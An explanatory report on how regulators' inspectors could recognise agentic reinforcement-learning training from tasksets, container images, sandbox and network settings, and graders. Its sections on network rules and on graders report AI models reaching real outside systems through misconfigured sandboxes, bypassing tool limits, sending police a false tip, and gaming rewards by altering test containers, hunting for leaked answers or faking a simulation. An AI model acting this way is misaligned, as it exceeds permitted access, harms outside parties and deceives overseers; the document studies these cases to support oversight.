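In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* converted 23 existing tasksets, with about 365,000 tasks, to the verifiers format. This release, the company's largest, gives an idea of what an inspector might find on a developer's disks.

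| Kind of work | Tasksets | Tasks | What the tasksets typically supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | About 198,000 | A code project, a container image and tests |
| Terminal use | 4 | About 28,600 | An instruction, a container image and tests |
| Web search | 8 | About 137,600 | Questions and scoring |

The software tasks are easy to recognise even without a harness. One row in *SWE rebench V2*, for instance, lists a saved version of a plug-in for the web-development tool webpack, the human programmers' change, and a prebuilt container image, which would be unnecessary for just asking a model a question.

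The search tasks are much harder to identify. Seven of the eight tasksets come with no tools, because Prime Intellect expects the harness to provide a search tool. Codex, for example, has web search built in. Only BrowseComp-Plus, with 830 tasks, supplies its own tool, which searches a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents so that researchers can repeat the same test. The other seven tasksets contain about 136,700 tasks, or 37 percent of the whole release. On disk, these tasks are questions with ways of scoring the answers, much like a general-knowledge quiz.

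DeepDive, a set of difficult research questions, has been packaged both with and without tools. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in 2025, its DeepDive environment included tools to search the web, open pages and submit an answer. An inspector reading that package would have immediately recognised that it was for a web agent. The 2026 taskset draws on the same source, but the harness supplies the tools.

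A developer could therefore truthfully declare only its tasksets while training a research agent on tens of thousands of questions. The lack of tools in the declaration would not be suspicious either, because Prime Intellect's *Tasksets* advises authors that most tasksets need no special tools or harness. Inspectors might be able to tell from bills whether the harness could search the web. The 2025 environment sent its searches through a commercial service called Serper, and large-scale training on the live web would probably leave a long record of paid searches.

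### What counts as one

The release's title refers to more than 365,000 "environments", but in its text the same items are called tasks. Barber and Denain found suppliers using "environment" just as loosely. The number of tasks is also uncertain, because the post gives more than one figure for several tasksets.

| Taskset | Count in the main table | Other counts in the same post |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 83,519 | 88,130 |
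| OpenSWE | 36,884 | 45,320 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 after filtering and checks |
| Scale-SWE | 17,202 | 20,181 before checks |
| SWE-Lego | 15,903 | 4,432, or 4,323 after checks |
| Multi-SWE | 6,835 | 4,703 for training, of which 2,232 passed checks |

Some of the differences can be explained. The Multi-SWE figure includes 2,132 evaluation tasks as well as the 4,703 training tasks. The main table gives the size of Scale-SWE after Prime Intellect removed faulty tasks, but the size of SWE-rebench V2 before that step. Using the checked version of SWE-rebench V2, which the software loads by default, would lower the total by about 25,800 tasks. The post does not explain the two figures for SWE-smith. Harbor, another registry, has a filtered copy of SWE-smith with only 12,942 tasks.

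None of this suggests that anyone meant to mislead, but a dishonest developer could choose whichever figure suited it and defend the choice. The range of possible figures is even wider for OpenEnv's *Agent World Model*, a single catalogue entry that contains 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks.

Some tasksets have no fixed size, because the verifiers library allows a program to generate new tasks without limit, and each run sets how many to use. In July, the documentation required such programs to produce the same sequence every time, so an inspector could have regenerated the tasks. By October, it required this only of developers who wanted to resume an interrupted run. For other runs, the traces may be the only record of the tasks the model was given.

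There is no standard unit for a declaration. A regulator could count each distinct task that a developer used in at least one training rollout, and require the taskset's version and any filters alongside the number. This would work for endless tasksets and exclude tasks that were downloaded but never used, but it would still need a rule for duplicates. The library's hash covers a task's exact data, which may include its position in the list. Moving a task could therefore change its hash, so the library also lets authors assign a permanent identifier. The identifier would be better for counting tasks, and the hash for checking that their contents had not changed.

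### Which fields come for free

Inspectors would prefer a declaration that uses information the software already produces, because this takes less work and leaves less room for error. The next table sorts the likely fields by the source of their contents.

| Field | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version, dependencies | Package files | The author can omit a dependency |
| Action and observation types | OpenEnv definitions | One text field may accept almost anything |
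| Tool names and arguments | MCP tool list | Many environments don't use MCP |
| Task hash | verifiers trace | Covers the data, not the scoring code |
| Model, taskset and harness | verifiers run configuration | Separate from the taskset, so easy to leave out |
| Persistent state, reward range, licence, origin | NVIDIA manifest | Partly depends on what the author enters |
| Number of training rollouts | Not in the environment | Requires the developer's training logs |
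| Training or evaluation use | Not in the environment | The same package can serve both |
| Environments the developer left out | None | Requires evidence from elsewhere |

NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.environment.manifest* has the most detailed format of these. One field records whether the environment keeps state during a session, and another records whether a session covers a step or a whole episode. Together they come close to the two-part threshold for an agentic environment. Authors can leave both fields blank for at least some kinds of environment, but a regulator could make them compulsory without inventing a new format. The format also labels each dataset as training, validation, benchmark or example material, though the label records the dataset's intended purpose, not what a developer later did with it.

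### If the leading laboratories use something else

All of these formats are public, but the developers of most concern under a tool-only regime may not use them, and those developers publish little about their internal software. Hugging Face writes that leading laboratories train each model together with its own harness, which suggests they need interchangeable parts less than open-source developers do. When Prime Intellect opened its registry, it complained that startups were building environments to sell exclusively to a few closed laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI both contributed projects to the Agentic AI Foundation in October, but neither appears in OpenEnv's August list of committee members.

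There are also reasons to standardise. A supplier with several customers saves work if they all accept one format, and two environment suppliers already back OpenEnv. Mercor is on its committee, and Surge supports the project. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its suppliers to use particular sandbox frameworks. If they are right, at least some standardisation already exists inside a leading laboratory, whether or not the standard is public. The public formats are also becoming easier to combine. The verifiers library fully supports tasks from Harbor and has early support for those from OpenEnv and NVIDIA, and OpenEnv can convert verifiers environments into its own packages.

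A shared format would not make the environments public. In explaining why it joined OpenEnv, Microsoft lists private environments and private evaluations among the benefits. The objection therefore applies most to an inspector who hopes to learn what a laboratory uses by browsing public registries, and less to one with access to the laboratory's own files. Whatever the format, training software must start a task, pass on the model's actions and collect a score, and the laboratory's engineers could point to the code that does each.

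The inspector could also ask the developer to convert its private environments into a public format, but should keep the originals. OpenEnv's converter leaves out compiled programs and common types of files that hold secrets, such as passwords. The converted copy would have a different hash and might not behave the same way, so the inspector would need to run some tasks in both versions and compare the results.

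## Reading container images and sandbox settings

For software and terminal tasks, developers usually start each sandbox from a container image. An inspector can learn a lot from the image, but several of the facts that matter most for agency are in the launch settings, which developers usually store separately.

### What an image contains

A container image stores its files in layers and its start-up settings in a short configuration file. Each layer records the files that one build step added, changed or deleted, and the container software stacks the layers to produce the final set of files. Images can share layers, so a thousand tasks that need the same version of Python can use one stored copy.

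Developers write the steps in a build file. An invented one for the date library might read:

```
FROM python:3.11
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git
COPY datelib/ /work/datelib/
RUN pip install pytest -e /work/datelib
WORKDIR /work/datelib
CMD ["sleep", "infinity"]
```

The first line starts from a public image that contains Python. The next three lines install a version-control program, copy in the library as it was before the bug fix, and install both the library and a testing tool. `WORKDIR` sets the folder where commands run.

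The last line is the start command, which here makes the container wait indefinitely. An idle container is probably waiting for something outside to send it commands, whereas a container for a website would normally start the website. This clue is modest because programmers also start idle containers to work in by hand, and a harness can override the start command at launch.

Layers can contain files that are not visible in the finished sandbox. If one step copies in a password and a later step deletes it, the password disappears from the running container but stays in the earlier layer, where an inspector can extract it. Merging the layers into one before handing over the image would remove the password. The build file is usually not in the image, so the inspector should request it separately.

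### What the content hash proves

Registries identify images by a content hash. The software computes a hash for the configuration file and for each layer, using a standard method called SHA-256, and lists these hashes in a small file called the manifest. The image's hash is the hash of the manifest:

image hash = SHA-256(manifest)

manifest = SHA-256(configuration), SHA-256(layer 1), …, SHA-256(layer n)

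Changing one byte of one file changes the hash of its layer, which changes the manifest and therefore the image's hash. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to produce a different image with the same hash. If a developer declares a hash in March and hands over the image in September, the inspector can recompute the hash to confirm that the image has not changed. A name such as `python:3.11` gives no such assurance, because its publisher can attach it to a new image at any time.

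A mismatch proves much less, because one sandbox could appear under several hashes. Rebuilding the date library's image a month later would probably give a new hash even if nobody had touched the build file, because the Python image, the downloaded packages and the files' timestamps would have changed. Converting an image to another format also changes its hash. NVIDIA's ProRL Agent, for example, packs each image into a single Singularity file, because shared computing clusters typically forbid Docker, the most widely used container software. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers can have it rebuild every image from scratch or reuse an old one when the list of dependencies is identical. If the hashes don't match, the inspector should compare the files. A signed build record would help by linking each hash to the build file that produced it.

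### Settings outside the image

The image's hash usually does not cover the network rules, memory limits or folders that a developer adds at launch, so two sandboxes with the same hash may differ in whether they can reach the internet. The next table rates what an inspector might read in an image and its launch settings. The ratings are judgements and do not follow an established scale.

| Item | Usual location | Evidence of agency |
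|---|---|---|
| State that survives between turns | Harness code and sandbox logs | Strong; half of the two-part definition |
| Program that receives commands from outside | Image | Fairly strong |
| Credentials | Launch settings, sometimes the image | Strong if they open accounts the model can change, otherwise weak |
| Snapshots | Storage system | Strong if taken during a rollout, otherwise weak |
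| Outbound network access | Launch settings and firewall | Moderate |
| Installed tools | Image | Weak, except for specialized ones such as browser controls |
| Mounted files | Launch settings | Weak, but they may identify the task |
| Time limit | Launch settings or harness | Weak |
| Memory limit | Launch settings | Very weak |

The harness determines whether state survives between commands, since it may keep one container running for a whole rollout or start a new one for every command. The logs can distinguish these cases, although the image is the same in both. If the logs record 10,000 rollouts, 10,000 containers and 300,000 commands, then each container received 30 commands on average, and later commands could act on files that earlier ones had changed. A grader that runs 30 tests on a finished answer would produce the same average, so the inspector also has to check that the model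 wrote something between the commands.

ProRL Agent puts a small *execution server* inside each container to receive the model's actions, carry them out and return the results. Finding a program like this in an image is better evidence than finding Python or a command line, which are common in all kinds of images.

*Installed tools* show only what the model started with. Cheng and colleagues used one image of about 1.1 gigabytes for every subject, with little beyond Python and some scientific libraries, and their models installed chemistry software themselves. By comparison, they note that separate images for thousands of software-repair tasks can take up to 6 terabytes. An inspector would learn almost nothing about the tasks from the shared image. The *added files* would identify the long-document tasks much better, because the researchers placed the reports in a folder of the sandbox.

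*Credentials* can lead to evidence outside the developer's control, because the company that issued a key may have its own record of when someone used it. A key for downloading packages provides little evidence about agency, but a login for an e-mail account suggests that the model could send messages.

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes its memory. Developers may take one before the model's first action just to avoid repeating the set-up. A snapshot taken partway through a rollout lets them try several continuations from the same point, and an inspector can read the model's unfinished work in it.

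A long time limit may only mean that the tests are slow. In ProRL Agent, scoring takes from a few milliseconds to several minutes. Memory limits mostly reflect the size of the project.

### Comparing network rules with traffic

Network access is easy to misread because the prompt, the settings and the actual connections may not match. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into an invented company's computers to find hidden information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

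Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing 141,006 runs. An inspector who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of picking any of the six. Checking network logs with a program would be more practical, since it can examine every connection. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier that detects unexpected internet access as it happens, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched its recent evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system.

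Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal.

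Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. An inspector who saw a setting that allowed internet access would not have known from it that the model could end up on a police website. In the case involving the fetching tool, an inspector who read only the tool's limits would have underestimated what the model could reach.

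*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such workarounds. Anthropic also extended its review to the reinforcement-learning environments in which Claude has internet access. This is a useful admission for inspectors that such environments exist, but it does not show how often training runs break a network rule. The October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, and the cases it describes come from evaluations and internal use.

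An inspector should compare what the model was told in its prompt, what the settings allowed, and what was recorded in a log kept outside the sandbox. A log inside the sandbox is less reliable because the model may be able to edit it. The inspector could also start a sandbox from the declared files and try to connect to an outside address, but this tests only the current settings, so the logs still have to cover the dates of the training. For example, this test should have shown no live internet access in Anthropic's evaluation sandboxes just after the October change, even though earlier runs had it.

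### Running thousands of sandboxes

The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter AI model in more than 10,000 environments across over 20 fields, with up to 32,000 running at once, according to its LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026).

Meituan's coding tasks run in sandboxes that all offer the same tools for searching, reading and editing files and running commands. A scheduler starts sandboxes in the background, distributes tasks among machines and recycles the sandboxes afterwards, with thousands running in parallel. The total of 32,000 may also include Meituan's other main type of environment, made up of databases and the code for tools that work on them, so it is not necessarily a count of containers.

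ProRL Agent works on a smaller scale, running hundreds of rollouts at a time. It divides each rollout into starting the container, running the agent and scoring the result, and gives each stage its own pool of workers. The system is separate from the training program, which sends it a task over a network connection and receives a transcript and a reward.

The sandboxes can run on different machines from the AI chips that update the model, possibly in another company's data centre, so an inspector who visits the training cluster might find no sandboxes. Records of the messages between the two systems would be more useful than either set of machines, because they would link a particular task and reward to a training run.

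A high number of containers is weak evidence of agent training on its own, since large software companies also run thousands of them. The pattern of use could be more informative. Training with GRPO starts several identical sandboxes for one task, compares their scores, and repeats this for many other tasks, while ordinary software testing usually runs a test once for each change to the code. However, repetition doesn't always involve a model. Prime Intellect checked its tasks by applying the known correct fix in fresh sandboxes and retrying failures up to ten times.

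### A registry of 135,000 images

Prime Intellect also stores about 135,000 prebuilt images for open-source tasks and believes this is the largest such catalogue of any sandbox provider. It keeps its own copies partly because Docker Hub, a widely used public registry, limits downloads, and a thousand simultaneous rollouts would reach the limit immediately.

The number of images is a poor guide to the number of tasks. Prime Intellect's July release included about 226,600 software and terminal tasks, so many must share an image or use one stored elsewhere.

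An inspector could compare the hashes of images on a developer's disk with those in a public catalogue to identify exact copies of known tasks without opening them. This would miss rebuilt or converted images and any that developers had made privately.

Some images also contain part of the grader. The original R2E-Gym images include the grading tests in a folder the model can read. Prime Intellect hides such files until scoring, because a model in training might use them to earn the reward without solving the task. An image with no tests may therefore still belong to a task graded by tests.

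### Other uses for the same images

An image on a developer's disk doesn't prove that the developer trained an agent with it. Software teams routinely test changes in containers like the date library's, which hold a project, its dependencies and its tests. Companies that sell coding agents also need sandboxes for their customers' work. Prime Intellect offers its tasks for both evaluation and training, with the same image for both.

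The contents can make some of these explanations less likely. Software teams mostly test current code, so they would have little reason to keep images of thousands of unrelated projects, each frozen just before an old bug was fixed. A sandbox for customers would normally contain a customer's files or an empty workspace. But an evaluation could use the same collection of old bugs as training, and nothing in the images would distinguish the two.

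### Environments without containers

Many environments need no container image. A word game can run inside the training program as a few dozen lines of Python. Meituan's databases and tools could also run this way, even though its models act over many steps. The search tasks in Prime Intellect's release come as questions and scoring without tools, and most of them supply no image either.

Tasks on a graphical desktop may need a full virtual machine, which ProRL Agent supports. A virtual machine's disk is a different kind of file from a container image, so a search for container images alone could miss it. If a model trains on live websites, the developer may have no copy of the sites.

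Few containers may remain even if training used them, because schedulers recycle sandboxes as soon as rollouts end and a developer can delete the images after training. A disk without container images is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained only tools. The inspector would still need to read the environments' code and ask for the training logs, bills for rented sandboxes and records of downloads from image registries.

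## Reading graders to learn what was rewarded

Images and launch settings show only where a model could act, so an inspector has to read the grader to learn which results earned a reward. The grader is probably the most informative file in an environment, because training changes a model's weights according to the score, and anything that doesn't affect the score has little direct effect on the weights.

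A prompt can include instructions that the grader doesn't reward. In Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), an engineer trained a model to write short programs that paint flowers. The prompt specified 15 to 30 filled shapes, but the grader didn't count them. The paintings averaged seven to nine shapes, and the number of shapes had little relation to the reward in any of the three training runs.

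The grader's code alone may not show what was rewarded. In the watercolour project, nine-tenths of the reward came from AI models that judged the finished picture. In two of the runs, one of these judges compared each picture with examples from a collection of 178 paintings that the engineer had rated by hand. Replacing the collection would have changed what counted as a good painting without changing the code. Two settings chosen at launch also determined each judge's weight. An inspector therefore also needs the data that a grader reads, the names of any models it calls, and the settings for that run.

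The inspector also has to confirm that training used this grader's score. OpenEnv's *Rubrics* explains that some environments, including one for chess, calculate the reward elsewhere and can run a separate scoring component only to record extra information. Tracing the number that the training program receives back through the code would show where the reward came from.

### Exact answers and unit tests

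The simplest graders compare the model's answer with a stored one. Barber and Denain describe a task, set in a replica of the Bloomberg financial terminal, that asks for companies' five-year growth rates. The grader checks the figures the model returns. The model presumably has to look up the data, but the grader would be the same if the prompt had supplied it. An inspector can learn the subject and form of the rewarded answer from an exact-answer grader, but has to examine the tools and harness to learn how the model could reach it.

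Most of the search tasksets in Prime Intellect's July release train web research, but their graders reveal little about it because they mainly compare a final answer with an accepted one. WideSeek's grader reveals more. Some WideSeek tasks require a whole table, and the grader scores the individual entries, which suggests that the model has to collect many facts.

Unit tests that must go from failing to passing show that the reward depended on working code. The date library's grader, for example, doesn't reward a clear explanation or an elegant design. It also doesn't show that the model worked over several turns, because a harness could require the complete repair in one reply.

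### A spa booking from database to score

Graders that check the final state of a database are often the clearest evidence of agent training. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) prints most of the code for `day_spa_t0`, a task graded this way and written by a language model.

The database lists services, therapists and appointments. Each service has a category, a duration and a price, each therapist has specialties and is either available or not, and each appointment links a customer to a service and a therapist. Two more fields hold the customer and service that the grader will look for. The model has three tools:

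- `list_services` returns the services.
- `list_therapists` returns the therapists and their specialties.
- `book_appointment` checks that the therapist is free and offers the right kind of treatment, then adds the appointment and marks the therapist as unavailable.

The prompt comes from a customer called Sarah, who wants a Swedish massage with any available massage therapist and tells the model to book one without asking her to choose. The reference solution calls each tool once, in the order above, and books service S1 with therapist T1. The grader then goes through the appointments and applies this rule:

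```
score = 1 if any appointment has
            customer = target customer
        and service  = target service
        and status   = "booked"
score = 0 otherwise
```

The rule is short enough to work out what various rollouts would earn.

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Looks up both lists and books the massage | 1 |
| Guesses the right codes and books without looking anything up | 1 |
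| Books the massage, then tells Sarah that the booking failed | 1 |
| Books Sarah two massages with different therapists | 1 |
| Tells Sarah the massage is booked, but books nothing | 0 |
| Asks Sarah which therapist she prefers, and stops | 0 |

The grader rewards a change to the database, whatever the model writes to the customer. A model that stops to ask gets no reward, so the grading favours acting without confirmation, in line with the prompt. The booking tool enforces the rules about therapists, so the grader doesn't check them. An inspector who read only the grader might wrongly conclude that any therapist was acceptable.

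Suppose another task used the same database and tools but asked what a Swedish massage costs, and its grader checked the reply for the number 90. A model could earn that reward by looking up the price, guessing it, or reading it in the prompt if the developer had put the price list there, and none of these would change the database. A reply alone could not earn the reward for the booking. The booking grader is therefore enough to show that the developer rewarded an action, while the price grader would also suit an ordinary question-answering tool.

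One of the harder versions of the spa task requires a facial for sensitive skin, a gentle massage and a manicure within a budget. In almost all its failed attempts, GLM-5.1 selected a massage as gentle although the database listed its pressure as medium. The grader therefore rewards following the records over relying on general knowledge. The budget is $195 in the post's description but $200 in the prompt it prints, so an inspector would need the grader for that version to know which limit applied.

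Prime Intellect also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the whole collection of such tasks except the easiest. Average reward rose from 30 percent to about 70 percent, and the average rollout grew from about 8 turns to 24. In the earlier experiment with ordinary questions in a sandbox, rollouts became much shorter. Both graders scored results, so an inspector can't predict from such a grader whether training will lengthen or shorten rollouts.

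Some graders read both the conversation and the database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes graders automatically, gives the database priority when both bear on the same requirement, because a model can say it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. It uses the conversation only for things the database can't show, such as whether the model asked for confirmation before giving a refund.

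### Judging models and rewards for steps

A judging model can score work that has no single correct answer, but its instructions may reveal very little about what was rewarded. One of OpenEnv's examples uses the prompt "Rate the clarity of this explanation on a 0-10 scale." A developer could use that prompt to train a tutor, a document summariser, or an agent that writes weekly work reports. The inspector can't read the standard for clarity because it is in the judging model's weights.

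Specific instructions are much more useful. For a drawing of a pelican, the judge in OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* answers yes-or-no questions about features such as a long beak and a throat pouch. Even so, one judging model gave a drawing 0.639 on this part of the score, and another gave the same drawing 0.875. The inspector should therefore record the judging model's exact version and, if it is still available, run it on some saved attempts.

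Rewards for intermediate steps can be the most explicit kind, because the developer has to name the steps. *Reward recipes*, documentation from the AI security company Dreadnode, describes several reward settings for the same simulated world. The goal-only setting gives a bonus for success and penalties for stalling, errors and running out of steps. A general-purpose setting also rewards discovering computers, login credentials and access privileges. An inspector who found the general-purpose setting in a training command would know that the developer had rewarded parts of a network intrusion, even if no rollout reached its goal.

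But an environment can attach a reward to every step without its grader assessing every step. OpenEnv can take one final result, such as a win at chess, and give the same score to each move. Other step rewards depend only on format. OpenEnv describes an environment that gives 10 points for an answer in the required three-part format and deducts 10 otherwise, before it considers the content. Early in training, this reward might mostly teach formatting.

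### Reference solutions and empty attempts

At minimum, a working grader must pass the reference solution and fail a run that does nothing. For the spa task, the score must be 0 on the original database and 1 after replaying the three tool calls. SWE-rebench uses the same kind of check to decide which repair tasks are valid.

Prime Intellect tested the reference fixes for several public tasksets, and for some it also ran the tests with no edits.

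| Taskset | Tasks before checks | Tasks after checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Just over half of these tasks remained. Some of the removed tasks had broken images, others depended on a network connection or on timing, and some gave full marks for doing nothing. For SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect also dropped all tasks in programming languages whose images didn't work.

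The nominal number of tasks overstates how many could have taught a model anything, because broken tasks and tasks the model already solves give every attempt the same score. If a developer declared 4,703 Multi-SWE tasks, that would be the number it had downloaded, and fewer than half of those worked in Prime Intellect's sandboxes. Another developer might have repaired some of the rest, so its count of usable tasks could be higher.

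An inspector could run the same checks without a model if the developer supplies the reference solutions. If almost none of the solutions in a taskset pass, the taskset might be neglected, incompatible with the inspector's equipment, or included to pad a declaration.

### Correct work that scores zero

A task can pass both checks and still reject correct solutions. The human fix passes its own tests by definition, but those tests may depend on details that the prompt never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asks for type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the prompt doesn't give that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

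SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had already screened for such problems. OpenAI re-examined 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Those were the tasks most likely to have faults, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole set. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30 percent of all 731 public tasks were broken.

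Both of those collections are for evaluation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, which was made for training. Two AI models examined each test and wrote alternative fixes that followed the prompt. The researchers counted an error only when the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable, and they found such errors in 55 percent of the 2,001 tasks they judged.

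One of these tasks asks the model to warn users that a feature will be removed, but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Training therefore favoured matching a sentence that the prompt didn't contain. An inspector could have learned this by reading the test, but not from the prompt alone.

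Errors like this also make difficulty a less reliable clue to which generation of model a task was meant for, because a task that no model solves may be broken rather than advanced. In a sample of SWE-Gym's original tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74 percent of the tasks that the researchers' starting model never solved, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved.

The faults seem to affect training. Models trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. The researchers trained one starting model three times on each set, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

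Infrastructure failures can cause the same kind of error. In the watercolour project, a rollout scored zero if the painting took too long to render or the judge didn't respond. This affected about 1.5 percent of rollouts overall and 5.2 percent in the worst run, until the engineer began excluding them. An inspector would probably find these failures more easily in the logs than in the grader.

### Rewards for the wrong work

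Graders can also accept incorrect work. In the SWE-Gym audit, 26.1 percent of 1,854 distinct repairs that passed the tests were faulty because they broke something the tests didn't cover. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan, which found that 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks it examined in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym accepted a wrong repair.

A small mistake in a grader can make it accept most wrong attempts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compared faulty graders with strict ones on generated attempts. A faulty maths grader accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers because the correct number appeared somewhere before the final answer. A faulty grader for tool calls accepted 87 percent of wrong calls, including some that named the wrong tool. The strict versions accepted none. These rates do not show how often developers make such mistakes.

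Sometimes the grader accepts work that avoids the task. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task whose grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that contained no simulation. The program calculated the expected results from formulas in the specification and set one required measurement to zero.

Careful work can make graders much more accurate. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used 35,873 test cases to adjust a grader for a set of scientific tasks. In a later blind comparison with human reviewers, the grader accepted 2 of 100 invalid results and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. An inspector should therefore look for a developer's own tests of its graders rather than assume a high error rate.

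Reward hacking is harder to detect by reading the grader's code alone, because the weakness may be in the sandbox around it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. It worked because the official graders ran their tests in a container that the model could alter, and relied on the output. Prime Intellect has seen models hack rewards in its own training runs. It hides the grading files, but says this reduces the risk without eliminating it as long as scoring happens in the sandbox where the model worked. It plans to move scoring to a separate sandbox.

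Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult software tasks, with three attempts at each. The sandboxes had no internet access and contained no later versions of the code. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8, which did nothing that Gui regarded as cheating, still searched for an existing answer instead of working one out. At least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks, though this count includes searches of system folders that might have had an innocent purpose.

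Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The study observed only the finished models, so this remains a hypothesis. An inspector with the original environments could test it by checking whether the models could access the answers.

The training logs could then show how often cheating was rewarded. *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides the number of confirmed cheating attempts by the number of attempts that passed the visible tests. Including failed attempts in the denominator would make a weak model look honest because it rarely earned a reward. *Countdown-Code* also warns that a solution which passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may be a mistake rather than cheating.

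### A higher score without a pelican

OpenEnv's pelican environment shows how poorly a rising score can reflect the skill the prompt describes. The model writes code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, but it never sees the picture. The grader first rejects cheats, such as a hidden photograph or a written label. It then bases 35 percent of the score on geometry, including whether the wheels are level and similar in size, and 65 percent on a judging model's rating.

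In two of the training runs, OpenEnv's developers switched the judge off and rewarded only geometry. A small model's average geometry score on new drawings rose from about 0.37 before training to 0.62 in one run and 0.64 in the other. When the developers later had the judge score the drawings, the judge's score had barely risen from zero. The geometry score improved 23 times as much as the judge's score in one run and 45 times as much in the other. The model had learned to draw something like a bicycle, but not a bird. A drawing of two equal circles, a bar between them and a blob on top could get full marks for geometry.

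An inspector who read this grader could have predicted the result, since nothing in the geometry rules requires a bird. But in another run, with the judge switched on, the grader's code would have misled the inspector. It gave most of the weight to the judge's score, but that score was almost always zero. When all attempts get zero from the judge, the model can't learn from them which drawings would score higher, however heavily the score is weighted. The final drawings were no better than the untrained model's on either measure.

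The geometry rules also marked some correct drawings as wrong. If a model defined a wheel once and reused it, the grader missed the copies. Fixing this raised the geometry score of one drawing, a capybara on a unicycle, from 0.333 to 1.000. OpenEnv's developers found the fault by looking at low-scoring pictures, because it had not shown up in the average scores.

OpenEnv can record the score from each part of a grader separately, so an inspector should ask for those records as well as the total. They would show which parts of the reward varied during training and could have influenced the model. They can't establish what caused an improvement, however. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, made some models better at it.

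## Games, physics simulators and robot training

An environment for playing Go and a simulator in which a robot learns to walk both count as agentic under the two-part definition. Yet each trained system can do only its one task, and most tool-only proposals would allow both. Aguirre, for example, calls AI narrow if developers train it for one task or a small set and must retrain it for new ones. He would give limited systems a safe harbor from his proposed strict liability.

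Developers now also train general language models on games and build robot controllers from such models. This makes it hard for an inspector to exempt games and robotics altogether, though doing so could save a lot of work.

### What these environments contain

A board-game engine is usually the smallest of these environments. For Go, it stores the position of the stones, rejects illegal moves, removes captured stones and works out who won. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward for two-player games: nothing until the end, then 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 each for a draw. The opponent's strength also affects what the model learns, but the engine doesn't determine it. When the researchers trained a language model against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning improved less than that of a model playing against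 itself. An inspector should therefore ask which opponent the developer used.

A physics simulator calculates how bodies move and collide. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) is a library based on the MuJoCo physics engine, with nine humanoid robots, four four-legged robots and three models of the human body. In each environment, separate components define what the controller senses, how it drives the joints, the ground, the reward, and when a rollout ends, which is often when the body falls. The reward's name can indicate the type of task, as with `TargetXVelocityReward` for moving at a set speed and `MimicReward` for copying recorded movements.

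Training produces a controller, called a policy, that turns each observation into an action. One LocoMuJoCo policy took a real humanoid robot through a 43-second movement at 50 commands per second, or about 2,150 actions. Most software repairs need far fewer steps, but this policy only tracks a motion it is given. The walking policies in *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) follow a command of only three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate.

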